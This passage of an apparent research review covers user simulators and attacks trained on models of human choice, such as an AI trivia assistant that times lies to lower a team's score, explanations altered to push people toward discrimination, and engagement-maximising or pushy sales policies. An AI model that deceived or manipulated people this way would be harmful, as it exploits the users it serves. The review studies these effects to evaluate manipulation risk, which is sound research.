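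A simulated user may also lose track of its position and abandon it without any pressure. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who is supposed to insist on a particular kind of refund but accepts store credit instead. A researcher who looks only at the outcome might mistake this for skilful persuasion by the agent.

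They read about 50 conversations between agents and two small language models playing users, and sorted the failures by type. In 33% of the failures, the simulated user forgot or confused part of its goal, for example by returning both items when it was supposed to exchange one. In 23%, it contradicted its instructions, sometimes inventing credit card details it had been told it did not have. In 21%, it either ended the conversation before the agent had replied or never ended it, so that the conversation ran to the maximum length. The rest came from running out of turns (12%) or fixating on one part of the goal (11%).

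In a larger test, Mehri and colleagues broke each user's goal into parts, such as the tasks to complete, the user's background, and rules about how to behave. The simulated users then talked to an agent for up to ten turns, and a language model judged the status of every part after each turn. Its judgments matched people's 85.7% of the time. The simulators failed on roughly 10% to 40% of the parts, depending on the model and the benchmark. They were good at completing tasks and much worse at staying in character. On the airline tasks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 97.1% of its objectives but followed only 41.0% of its behavioural rules, such as being a private person who reveals little. The judge's agreement with people was lowest on those rules, at 72.7%, so the 41.0% figure warrants some caution.

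The researchers then trained simulators to keep track of their goals, using generated examples followed by reinforcement learning. This raised average scores by up to 14.1 percentage points. On the hardest set of goals, however, Llama-3.1-8B became better at its tasks but its fidelity to the user's background and personality fell from 73.6% to 59.0%. This drop is unfortunate for research on manipulation, because background and personality should distinguish a stubborn user from a gullible one.

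A probe for changes of belief needs a control. The team should run the same simulated users with a policy that makes no attempt to persuade, and measure how often they change position anyway. If 20% change position in neutral conversations and 25% in persuasive ones, persuasion accounts for at most a small part of the changes.

### Eleven kinds of trap

In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, argue that simulated customers give in too easily when an agent bargains. Their simulator is unrelated to UserLM-8B. They built a test set of 220 samples using 11 adversarial strategies, including false urgency, appeals to sunk costs and what they call cognitive traps. Each strategy is meant to make the simulated user abandon its goal or accept a poor deal.

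The language model GPT-4o scored the replies. On strategy, Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 38.3 when it answered immediately and 48.7 when it first reasoned about the situation. A version trained to reason as a customer with goals, trust and limited patience scored 60.0, and a larger version scored 74.5. Three human evaluators preferred the larger version to Gemini-2.5-Flash on 142 of the 220 samples and judged 40 to be ties.

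The trap set provides ready-made, hand-designed probe inputs, and the low scores are consistent with the easy compliance that Zhou and colleagues measured. But the scores measure only resistance, and nobody tried the 11 strategies on people for comparison. Real customers do fall for false deadlines. The training rewarded simulated users for spotting traps and counterattacking, which most shoppers don't do. A simulator that always wins the argument is also implausible, and testing against it would miss manipulation that works on real people. A team using these traps as probes would need to know how often each one works on people, so it could look for simulators that give in much more or much less often.

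### Centaur

The best-known probes of a model of human behaviour come from a dispute in cognitive science over Centaur, the language model that Namazova and colleagues tested. Binz, Akata and colleagues presented Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices. A typical transcript describes the task and then lists each thing the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened.

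Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, with a small set of new parameters added, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the new parameters were trained on these transcripts. They were trained only on the participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict what people chose and not how the experimenters had worded the task. Training took about five days on a single processor.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had held back from each experiment. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice the person actually made. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These scores are roughly equivalent to giving the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, 56% and 57% each time, respectively. Centaur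 beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also predicted people better than the alternatives did when familiar tasks were changed moderately. In one case, a task about spaceships became one about magic carpets, and in another, a choice between two slot machines became a choice among three. Centaur predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its training did not cover logic problems. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make its own choices in three kinds of experiment. In the one about exploring unfamiliar options, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8. Despite the similar earnings, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not explore as people do.

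Bowers (2025), a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on extreme versions of tasks on which it had predicted people well. In a digit span task, where a participant repeats a list of digits from memory, they varied the length of the list, and Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. People can commonly remember about seven (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, in *Science*). In a reaction-time task, Centaur could respond accurately in 1 millisecond when asked to. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, which sets out this critique, calls such behaviour "wildly implausible" and attributes it to the model's lack of the basic mechanistic limits on human cognition. It also argues that the original evaluation never put the model through severe tests.

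These are nearly pure examples of hand-designed probes. The researchers chose a response with a known human range, changed one feature of the input and compared the result with what people do. The memory result occurs because a language model has the whole prompt available while it writes its answer, so it can recall a list by copying it.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur used the instructions it received. Xie and Zhu had already reported, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that it still predicted well when they removed crucial information from the instructions. Liu and Ding made larger changes to the four tasks where Centaur fitted people best. In one condition, they deleted the instructions. In another, they replaced them with an instruction to press J every time, whatever else the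 text contained. In the most severe condition, they kept only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed.

Centaur's predictions got worse in every condition, so it did make some use of the missing text. But when given no instructions, or when told to press J, it still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses.

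The order to press J is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur's input still included the record of a real participant who had never received that order and kept pressing other keys. Given that record, a good predictor would predict that the participant would keep ignoring the instruction. Letting Centaur generate its own choices after the order would be a cleaner test. The condition with only key presses is stronger evidence, because it shows that habits in the sequence alone can account for much of the fit. A policy might exploit such a habit by collecting a run of easy agreements before making a larger request. Salespeople use the same tactic on people, however, so a team that found this response in a simulator would need human data before calling it an exploit.

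### Whether out-of-range prompts are a fair test

Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either critique. Hughes, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, reports that they did not answer questions from *Live Science* about Liu and Ding's results. In an interview with The New York Times (2025), Binz had defended the model's ability to generalise, citing the magic-carpet result. He agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a theory of the mind and said that his team was expanding the collection of experiments fivefold. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that the team had already toned down an earlier claim to have built the first true unified model of cognition.

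One defence of Centaur's 256-digit recall is that every model fails somewhere beyond its data. Digit-span experiments normally stop lengthening the list when the participant starts to fail, so a model has hardly any attempts by ordinary people at 256 digits to learn from. Some people can also memorise that many digits. *Skilled Memory* describes a volunteer who raised his span from 7 digits to about 80 through more than 250 hours of practice. With time to study, the memory athlete Andrea Muzii memorised 630 digits in five minutes, according to *One Minute Every Moment*, a forum essay on working memory. Centaur's recall is implausible because it was simulating an ordinary participant with no training. The millisecond response is implausible even for a trained person, because no amount of practice gets a signal from the eye to the hand that quickly.

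The probes seem a fair test of the published claim, which covered any experiment that can be expressed in natural language, as a list of 256 digits easily can. They are less damaging to Centaur as a tool for predicting a real participant's next choice in a fairly ordinary experiment, and researchers still value it for that. For example, *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) cites its success on tasks outside its training data as evidence that it transfers regularities of human behaviour from one task to another. But a good fit does not show that the model works as people do. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues found in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that other language models, given a description of one of Centaur's standard tasks but no training on it, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

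Whether a test of a simulated user is fair depends on what the policy can do. A film recommender cannot ask a viewer to recite digits, so it does not matter if the simulated viewer has unlimited memory for them. A tutoring policy can present 256 facts in one lesson, and a simulated student with perfect recall would reward it for doing so. A chatbot can ask for an instant answer, or for anything else a person could not give.

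Centaur also fails without any extreme prompt. Namazova and colleagues saw some runs that never adapted when the better of two options changed, and others that switched between the two as if choosing at random. Centaur also made substantially more errors than people did on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. It sometimes kept using the old rule and sometimes stopped using the right one after finding it. Centaur had not trained on this test, but the test is a standard one with ordinary inputs. If a simulated user doesn't adapt, a policy that wins it over once could keep collecting reward long after a real person would have switched.

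## Attacks trained on models of human choice and then tried on people

When a user model responds strangely, researchers usually have only indirect evidence of whether people would do the same. In a few experiments, they have checked directly by training an attack on a model of human choice and then running it on people. If they measure the effect on both the model and people, the difference shows roughly how much of the simulated effect was an artefact. The tasks were short and dull, and the stakes were a few cents or points in a quiz, so it was reasonable to try the attacks on volunteers.

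### Fifty rewards and a hundred choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides the clearest comparison. In its main task, a person picks one of two squares 100 times. Each pick produces either a smiley face worth one cent or a sad face worth nothing. Before each pick, a program called the adversary decides whether each square will pay. Its objective is to get the person to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it cannot reward only the target. Someone with no preference would choose the target half the time.

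Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a recurrent neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The network keeps a running summary of a player's choices and rewards and predicts the next choice. They then froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary each time the network chose the target. Finally, 157 people played against the trained adversary. In these games, the network only tracked each person's history so that the adversary could decide where to put the next rewards.

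The network chose the target on 76.4% of trials, and the people chose it on 70%. Relative to the 50% baseline, the effect was 26.4 points in simulation and 20 points in people, about three quarters as large.

The adversary mainly exploited the fact that players never see what the square they didn't pick would have given them. It opened with a run of rewards on the target and, once the player had settled there, used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it. After the opening run, it rewarded the target less often, saving rewards for moments when the player strayed. This trick probably carries over to people because the game hides the unchosen square's result from every player.

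Model error may not explain all of the missing quarter. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who faced the adversary. They also chose the adversary that scored best in simulation from 162 candidates (18 combinations of settings, each tested at nine points in training), which favours one that benefits from the network's errors. The 70% average, from 157 people, is also approximate. If their choices varied as much as those analysed on the same task in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), it has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, and the surviving share could be anywhere from about 66% to 86%.

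### Swapping the adversaries

Dezfouli and colleagues ran the same procedure on 1,000 artificial players that used Q-learning, a simple rule that estimates the reward from each option and favours the option with the higher estimate. They fitted a network to these players and trained a second adversary against it. They then tested each adversary on the network used to train the other.

| Adversary trained on | Tested on | Target chosen | Share of simulated effect |
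|---|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% | 100% |
| Network fitted to people | 157 people | 70% | 76% |
| Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learners | 55.2% | 20% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | The same network | 73.8% | 100% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Actual Q-learners | 73.4% | 98% |
| Network fitted to Q-learners | Network fitted to people | 58.1% | 34% |

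The adversary trained on the second network worked almost as well on the Q-learners that network imitated, so the method can work nearly perfectly when the players are simple and all follow the same rule. But each adversary lost most of its effect when used on the other network. If a team had assumed people were Q-learners, its adversary would have had a strong effect in simulation but would probably have lost most of it with real players. The 58.1% is only an estimate of what would have happened, because neither swap was tested on live people.

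The adversary behind the 55.2% result moved real people by 20 points. A team that had tested it only on Q-learners would have seen a 5-point effect and might have wrongly dismissed the attack as an exploit of one network. A large drop on another user model shows that a strategy depends on details of the model that trained it, but people may share those details.

The task comes from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, who found the same dependence using only simulated players. A reward schedule that adapted to each player and was optimised for Q-learners led them to choose the target 70% of the time. The rate was only 52% with a schedule optimised for a rival model of human choice, lower than the 55% with a crude schedule that put all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last.

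### Mistakes and trust

In another of Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common "go" shape and hold back when they saw a rare "no-go" shape. The adversary could change only when the no-go shapes appeared among the 350 trials, and it couldn't see how the person was doing. It placed more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. People made an average of 11.7 errors against this adversary, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order. The attack therefore worked on people, but the paper gives no matching figure for the network, so we can't tell how much of the effect was lost between the network and people.

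The analysis also excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, which in the training group was roughly the worst quarter. This is a sensible way to remove inattentive people, but it may also have removed those the adversary affected most, whom research on manipulation should be especially careful to keep.

The remaining experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round a person receives 20 units of money and invests some of it with a partner. The investment triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to play the partner and earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. They trained another to make the two players' total earnings equal. Both did significantly better at their objectives than a partner that repaid at random, and both did slightly worse with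 people than with the model of human choice.

### Why so much of the effect survived

Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to extrapolation error, and they used very small networks to limit it. The networks fitted to people had ten cells for the two-square task, eight for the go/no-go task and three for the trust game, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*. A network that small cannot store many odd responses for an adversary to find. But even a small model can extrapolate badly, as the straight-line model of viewing time does with only two parameters.

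The training data probably also helped. People in the trust-game data played with a partner whose repayments were random, so the data included responses to generous and stingy repayments in many orders. The no-go shapes in the other training set also appeared at random. Logs from a commercial recommender rarely have this variety.

If an attack fails on people, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest adding the new games to the training data, refitting the model and trying again. They expect this to converge often but did not test it. Repeating the cycle would gradually remove errors that an adversary can exploit, although each round exposes another group of people to the attack.

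### A rule written by hand

Dan and Loewenstein set up their task as a competition, open to people with mathematical models of choice or just hunches. Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem entered a hand-written rule that didn't use a fitted user model. The rule rewarded the target option at regular intervals, at first on every second click and later on every third, fourth or fifth. If the player tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. The rule placed the other option's rewards where a player committed to the target was unlikely to find them, or left them until the end.

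The 262 people who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry in the competition. They collected about 25 rewards each, no better than random choice, while the least biased players collected 28. The team's best fixed schedule, which did not respond to people's choices, still reached about 64%, according to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's account of the competition.

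The hand-written rule did as well on people as the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a neural network, although the two studies tested different groups. This makes the 70% figure easier to believe, since a good intuitive design can achieve about the same.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues attribute their result to people's attraction to regularity, which standard reward-learning models do not include. They could not rule out other explanations, such as a dislike of uncertainty or a wish to feel in control. If they are right, a policy trained on Q-learning users would gain nothing extra from offering a pattern, so the simulation would not expose a tactic that works on people.

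### Lying to a trivia team

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied teams rather than individual choices. Three students and an AI assistant answered 25 trivia questions. In each round, the students discussed their answers, then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team's score was the number of points it had given to whoever was right. For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time, and for the remaining 15 it tried to lower the team's score. It lied by backing the most accurate student in a round where that student was wrong. Each exposed lie reduced the students' trust in it, so it had to choose when to lie.

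The assistant planned its lies using a model of how the students' trust would change. For 12 teams, this was a cognitive model in which trust depends on counts of right and wrong answers. For the other 13, it was a neural network fitted to data from the game. Scores fell under both attacks, but the drop was significant only for the attack based on the neural network (p < 0.01, versus p = 0.12 for the cognitive model). The difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05).

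The neural network had also predicted more accurately how students divided their points, while the cognitive model did worse than assuming that everyone gets an equal share. Its greater accuracy may be why the neural network's attack was more harmful, but the attacks differed in other ways too. The neural network's attack was planned five rounds ahead to minimise the team's score, while the other was planned over the whole game to maximise the damage compared with having no assistant. With so few teams, the cognitive model's result is also weak evidence that its attack doesn't work on people. Musaffar and colleagues do not compare the damage they expected from simulation with the damage they observed, so the share that carried over to people can't be calculated.

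They replayed the same games with four language models, which were given the history, the students' chat and everyone's answers and then divided the points. The attack significantly reduced the scores of all four. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, but they had also started from higher scores. Using language models in place of the students would therefore have correctly shown that the attack works in this game, but could have given a wrong estimate of how much harm it does.

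### Altered explanations

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested an attack on people in a setting closer to an ordinary product. Participants saw an AI system's recommendation, along with scores for how much each feature or word had contributed to it, and judged, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a passage of text was biased. Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of between 42 and 80 people per task, then used gradient search to find scores that would push the modelled person towards discriminating against a chosen group. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to support it.

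New participants who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions, on at least one of two measures, in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, detecting toxic text, the effect was marginal. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the genuine ones. The network predicted only 65% of decisions correctly in the text-bias task, but the attack built on it worked on people. A user model can therefore be a mediocre predictor and still reveal a real weakness. Li and Yin do not report how large the effect was on the model.

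### Images that fool neural networks

Computer vision researchers have an older dispute about whether attacks found on neural networks also work on people. A slight change to the pixels can make a network label a picture of an elephant as a clock with high confidence. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. With unlimited viewing time, people chose the version that the networks also favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found much less agreement when they used synthetic patterns that look meaningless to people but that networks label with over 99% confidence. When people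 had to choose between four labels that all roughly suited the pattern, they picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The studies used different images and asked different questions, so both findings can be true. Together they suggest that an attack on a network can push people in the same direction, but usually much less strongly.

### From two squares to a conversation

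The three-quarters figure probably comes from favourable conditions. In the two-square task, a model of a person can be wrong only about how often the person clicks on each side. The adversary has just four options on each trial, since each square either pays or doesn't, so it has far less room for exploits than it would in a conversation. Dezfouli and colleagues also had data from hundreds of people doing the same task, whereas a new chatbot may say things that no user in the logs has seen.

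Three quarters is an average over one attack, and it would therefore be a mistake to use it as a discount for attacks that work differently. Suppose a chatbot moves simulated users 4 points on a ten-point belief scale. Applying the discount gives an estimated real effect of 3 points. But the real effect may be close to zero if the chatbot got its result by telling users that they had already changed their minds, or more than 4 if it used a tactic that the simulator underrates.

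Given these experiments, a manipulation finding can't be dismissed merely because the policy trained only on simulated people. An adversary that had never played against a person moved people's choices by 20 points just by timing one-cent rewards. A chatbot could also have arguments, personal information and a relationship with the person, none of which this adversary had. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of Veerabadran's co-authors, calls targeted manipulation one of his largest fears about AI and predicts that it will become more powerful as AI improves. The image experiments are far from showing that, since they moved people by only a few points.

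The design of these experiments would carry over to conversation more easily than their numerical results. A team could train a chatbot to steer simulated users toward one of two gift cards of equal value, then test it on volunteers and tell them afterwards what it had been doing. Developers already test some assistants on real users after training them in simulation, but they do so to see whether the assistants are helpful. The team would need to report the effect of each tactic separately, for both simulated users and volunteers, because one tactic may work as well on people as it did in simulation while another fails.

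## Limits on how much engagement a simulated user may show

Few teams can test a manipulative policy on volunteers, so most need another way to decide which simulated responses to believe. The easiest is to set a plausibility limit, a stated bound beyond which the team treats a response as an error in the user model. Limits on engagement can be hard, based on physical facts; statistical, based on records of what people have done; or dynamic, restricting how engagement can change as a person tires, gets bored or leaves.

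### Hard limits

No human data is needed to show that a simulated viewer who watches for 1,800 minutes in one day is wrong, because a day has only 1,440 minutes. The product also sets hard limits. For example, a viewer can't finish a ten-minute video in two minutes at normal speed, and a chat user can't type 2,000 words in ten seconds.

The limit that sleep places on viewing time depends on the period measured. People can stay up all night, so the limit for a single day is still 1,440 minutes, but nobody can do that every night for a month. If a team allows six hours of sleep a night, the limit on average viewing over a month is 1,080 minutes a day.

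The team should apply the same limits to its logs before fitting a user model to them. A family of four sharing one account can log 30 hours of viewing in a day, and a model fitted to that account will learn to simulate one person who watches that much.

Hard limits almost never reject real behaviour, but they also exclude very little implausible behaviour. A simulated viewer could watch for 17 hours a day, every day, without breaking any of them.

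### Statistical limits

A statistical limit compares a simulated session with *n* recorded human sessions. The rank-based p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of human sessions at least as extreme) / (*n* + 1).

The added 1 counts the simulated session as part of the group. If the simulator were perfect, its session would be equally likely to take any rank in that group, so *p* would be 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. Suppose a simulated viewer watches for 200 minutes and 4 of 999 human sessions lasted at least that long. Then *p* is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005, and a team with a limit of 0.01 would flag the session.

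With 999 human sessions, *p* cannot fall below 0.001. If nobody in the sample had a session as long as five hours, a five-hour session that one person in a million might have gets the same *p* of 0.001 as an impossible 30-hour session. To reach one in a million, the team would need 999,999 human sessions. It could instead fit a curve to the longest sessions and extend it, but then the limit would depend on extrapolation, which is the problem the limit was meant to catch.

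If a team runs 10,000 simulated sessions, it should expect about ten to get the minimum *p* of 0.001 even with a perfect simulator. It is therefore better to check whether far more than ten do.

A low p-value doesn't show that people could never behave as the simulated user did. The human sessions come from people using existing systems, and a policy that really manipulated people would also make them behave in ways those sessions don't contain. The team should therefore investigate when a simulated user exceeds a statistical limit, but shouldn't dismiss a manipulation finding for that reason alone.

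### Data on ordinary use

The right statistical limit varies a great deal between tasks, even for one kind of product. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses two sets of real sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on documents and other deliverables. In the set of shorter jobs, the median session had 7 user turns and the middle 80% had between 5 and 11. In the set of longer projects, the median was 26 and the middle 80% had between 8 and 65. The paper capped every simulated session at 30 turns, which is nearly three times the length of a long session in the first set, but at least a tenth of the real sessions in the second set must have gone well past that cap.

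Experiments on real users show roughly how much a system change can plausibly affect engagement. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a chatbot platform, in which a "relational" persona increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. Among people who came to socialise, exchanges in the first session rose by 17% to 18%. If the same change made simulated users triple their time, the team should suspect the simulator. A policy trained to maximise engagement may find a change with a much larger effect than one hand-picked persona, so the team should not treat 11% as a ceiling.

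A team also has to define a session before limiting its length. The experiment's main analysis started a new session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the results held with 60 and 90 minutes. If someone chats for an hour, stops for 40 minutes and chats for another hour, the 30-minute rule counts two ordinary sessions, while the 60-minute rule counts one long one. The team must use the same rule for people and simulated users.

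*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that users of a real feed returned sooner after long sessions, although most people would expect them to take a longer break. The median time to the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after briefer ones, and the pattern held at all nine cut-offs tested, from 2 to 38 minutes. The most likely explanation is that keen users both stay longer and return sooner. Any one of them may still need a longer rest after an unusually long session, so to set a limit based on fatigue, a team has to compare each person's long sessions with the same person's short ones.

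These studies measure turns, return times and percentage changes, so a team that wants a limit in minutes per day will need logs from its own product.

### Budgets and boredom

Some simulators have rules that limit engagement. In the budget rule of Ie and colleagues, the limit depends on the bonus, which reached 95% of each video's length in the 30-hour example. To keep a viewer with budget *B* from watching for more than *M* minutes per session, a designer can cap the bonus at a fraction 1 − *B*/*M* of the video's length. For a 90-minute budget and a three-hour maximum, that fraction is one half. This limits the length of each session, but the rule doesn't stop the viewer from starting another a minute later.

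RecSim's tutorial, *Developing an Environment* (2019), uses a stricter budget in a simulation about "chocolate" and "kale". Chocolate is content that people watch eagerly and regret, while kale is less engaging but leaves them satisfied. Each item has a kaleness *k* between 0 and 1. The viewer's accumulated exposure *n* and satisfaction evolve as

*n*ₜ₊₁ = β*n*ₜ + 2(*k* − ½) + noise, satisfaction = 1/(1 + e^(−τ*n*)),

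where β is how much of the past the viewer retains and τ is the viewer's sensitivity. With β = 0.9, τ = 0.2 and no noise, a diet of pure chocolate pushes *n* down to −10 and satisfaction to 12%. But each item chosen costs one unit of budget however the viewer feels, so the miserable viewer sits through exactly as many items as a happy one.

A model of boredom can give a more realistic decline. Liu Leqi, Fatma Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, represent a person's satiation with item *k* at time *t* as

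*s*ₖ,ₜ = γₖ(*s*ₖ,ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₖ,ₜ₋₁) + noise,

where *u* is 1 if the system showed the item at the previous step and 0 otherwise, and γₖ is the share of satiation that persists. The reward for showing the item is *b*ₖ − λₖ*s*ₖ,ₜ, where *b*ₖ is its reward when fresh and λₖ is how strongly satiation reduces it.

With *b* = 3, γ = 0.5, λ = 3 and no noise, playing the same song repeatedly earns rewards of 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on towards zero. After three steps without the song, the reward recovers to about 2.6. With γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.5, the fifth play in a row earns about −0.5, and the reward eventually approaches −3. The listener cannot leave, because the basic model requires the system to recommend something at every step. Liu Leqi and colleagues note that a designer can add an option to recommend nothing, with a reward of zero.

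In this model, the simulated user tires of individual songs but never of listening, so a policy can't collect reward endlessly by repeating one song but can by rotating through several. When all items share the same properties and there is no noise, rotation is provably the best policy. If a policy rotates through ten songs with the first set of parameters, satiation with each song falls to about 0.001 by the time the song returns, and every play yields a reward of about 2.997, no matter how long the user has been listening. This doesn't matter for choosing a playlist, which was the model's purpose, but a team studying compulsive use would need to add a variable for general fatigue.

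*Learning to Take a Break* gives each user two hidden states, drive and interest, which balance each other through the Lotka–Volterra equations, originally a model of predator and prey populations. Pushing users to consume more risks burning them out, so a policy can gain by prompting them to stop. This kind of limit may be much harder to exploit than a fixed cap because overuse lowers later reward, but it still depends on the equations roughly describing how people behave.

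### The simulated user who never leaves

Real people limit what a system can do to them mainly by leaving. Many simulators omit this or make it too rare. Suppose a sales chatbot may send up to 50 messages. Each pushy message has a 2% chance of closing the sale and a 10% chance of driving the customer away. For each gentle message, those chances are 1% and 2%.

| Tactic | Sales to customers who can leave | Sales to customers who never leave |
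|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 17% | 64% |
| Gentle | 26% | 40% |

The gentle tactic wins with real customers, but the pushy tactic wins easily if the simulated customer always answers, because persistence then has no penalty. This can happen even when every answer is one that some customer might give, in which case a probe that looks for implausible replies one at a time would find nothing.

Zhang, Yin and Li (2021) make a similar complaint about booking systems in *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. A simulated user who patiently answers everything gives the policy no clear penalty for asking the same question twice. In their simulator, repeated questions, irrelevant replies and overlong conversations change the user's emotions. If negative emotions exceed a set share of the total, the user ends the conversation with some probability. This is an improvement, but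 a policy might learn to prolong a conversation indefinitely by adding just enough pleasing replies to keep the negative share below the threshold.

The best evidence on leaving comes from *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), which uses 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most of the customers were parents looking for a match for a son or daughter, and 793 customers paid. Chen chose up to three points in each of a sample of 374 conversations. At each point, a language model was given the customer's profile and the conversation so far, and asked to write the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

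Among people who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Only 21.9% of real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked the price. The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers and 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the offer. After a neutral question, 3.5% of real customers and 4.7% of simulated ones did. A policy trained on these simulated customers would therefore especially overestimate how well sales pitches work.

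In Chen's test, telling the simulator that it may be bored, impatient or unwilling to reply nearly eliminated the average error, but the simulator still didn't distinguish customers who were losing interest from the rest. On a 0-to-4 scale of closeness to buying, the original simulator overrated non-buyers by 0.40 and buyers by 0.09. With the new instruction, it overrated non-buyers by 0.10 and underrated buyers by 0.19. The gap between the groups hardly changed, at 0.30 before and 0.29 after, because the instruction made the simulator more reluctant for both. A statistical limit on the overall rate of resistance would not have caught this problem.

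The study covers one service in one culture, and nobody checked the classifier's labels against human judgement, although a classifier from a different model family gave a similar result. The method also compares only messages that real customers sent, so it can't measure how often a simulator keeps talking where a person would have gone silent. The problem may well be worse than these figures suggest.

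### Recent engagement models and their errors

Several simulators from 2025 and 2026 address parts of this problem. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) follows 1,000 simulated users for 30 days. Each user is casual, engaged or highly active, has occasional days of unusually high use, and may leave for good. The chance of leaving depends on a personal baseline and on recent changes in engagement. Simulating a whole month is a clear advantage over simulating isolated sessions. But if rising engagement makes users less likely to leave, a policy that increases viewing also weakens the limit on viewing.

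*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) uses an older simulator in which users leave and return depending on how varied the recommendations are. A policy trained in this simulator will learn that variety keeps users coming back, but only because the designers built in that assumption.

The learned engagement model in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* predicts likes, shares, favourites, dislikes and comments on short videos, but has no signal for leaving. The researchers also removed anyone with fewer than 150 recorded events, so the model never learned from people who gave up early. Dislikes made up about 2.1% of events in users' histories, and the researchers raised them to 11.4% of the responses the model learned to predict, so that it would learn to predict rare signals. This may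 make simulated viewers dislike videos too often, and a team would have to check for that before comparing their dislike rate with a human one.

The researchers sorted 200 of the model's errors by hand. They attributed 48% to randomness or to circumstances the model couldn't observe. In 22%, the model identified the right topic but misjudged the user's taste, in 18% it lacked knowledge about the item, and in 12% its reasoning was faulty. The size of the first group suggests that a simulator shouldn't be expected to predict each response, and that comparing distributions is fairer. But all 200 errors came from single predictions. In the paper's only longer test, which ran for ten turns, the simulator itself awarded the reward, and the researchers acknowledge that errors may compound from turn to turn.

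*Beyond Action Imitation* (2026), which simulates people seeing online advertisements, requires responses to be consistent. A user who clicks should normally report satisfaction of at least 3 out of 4, and one who gives negative feedback should normally report 1. Any exception needs an explanation, such as an accidental tap. These rules would catch a user who keeps clicking while reporting misery, but not one who watches for 17 hours and reports a 4 every time. Allowing explained exceptions also weakens the rules, because a language model can invent an explanation for almost anything.

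### What a cap hides

The simplest way to enforce a limit is a cap, which replaces any value above the maximum with the maximum. This makes the output look reasonable without correcting the user model.

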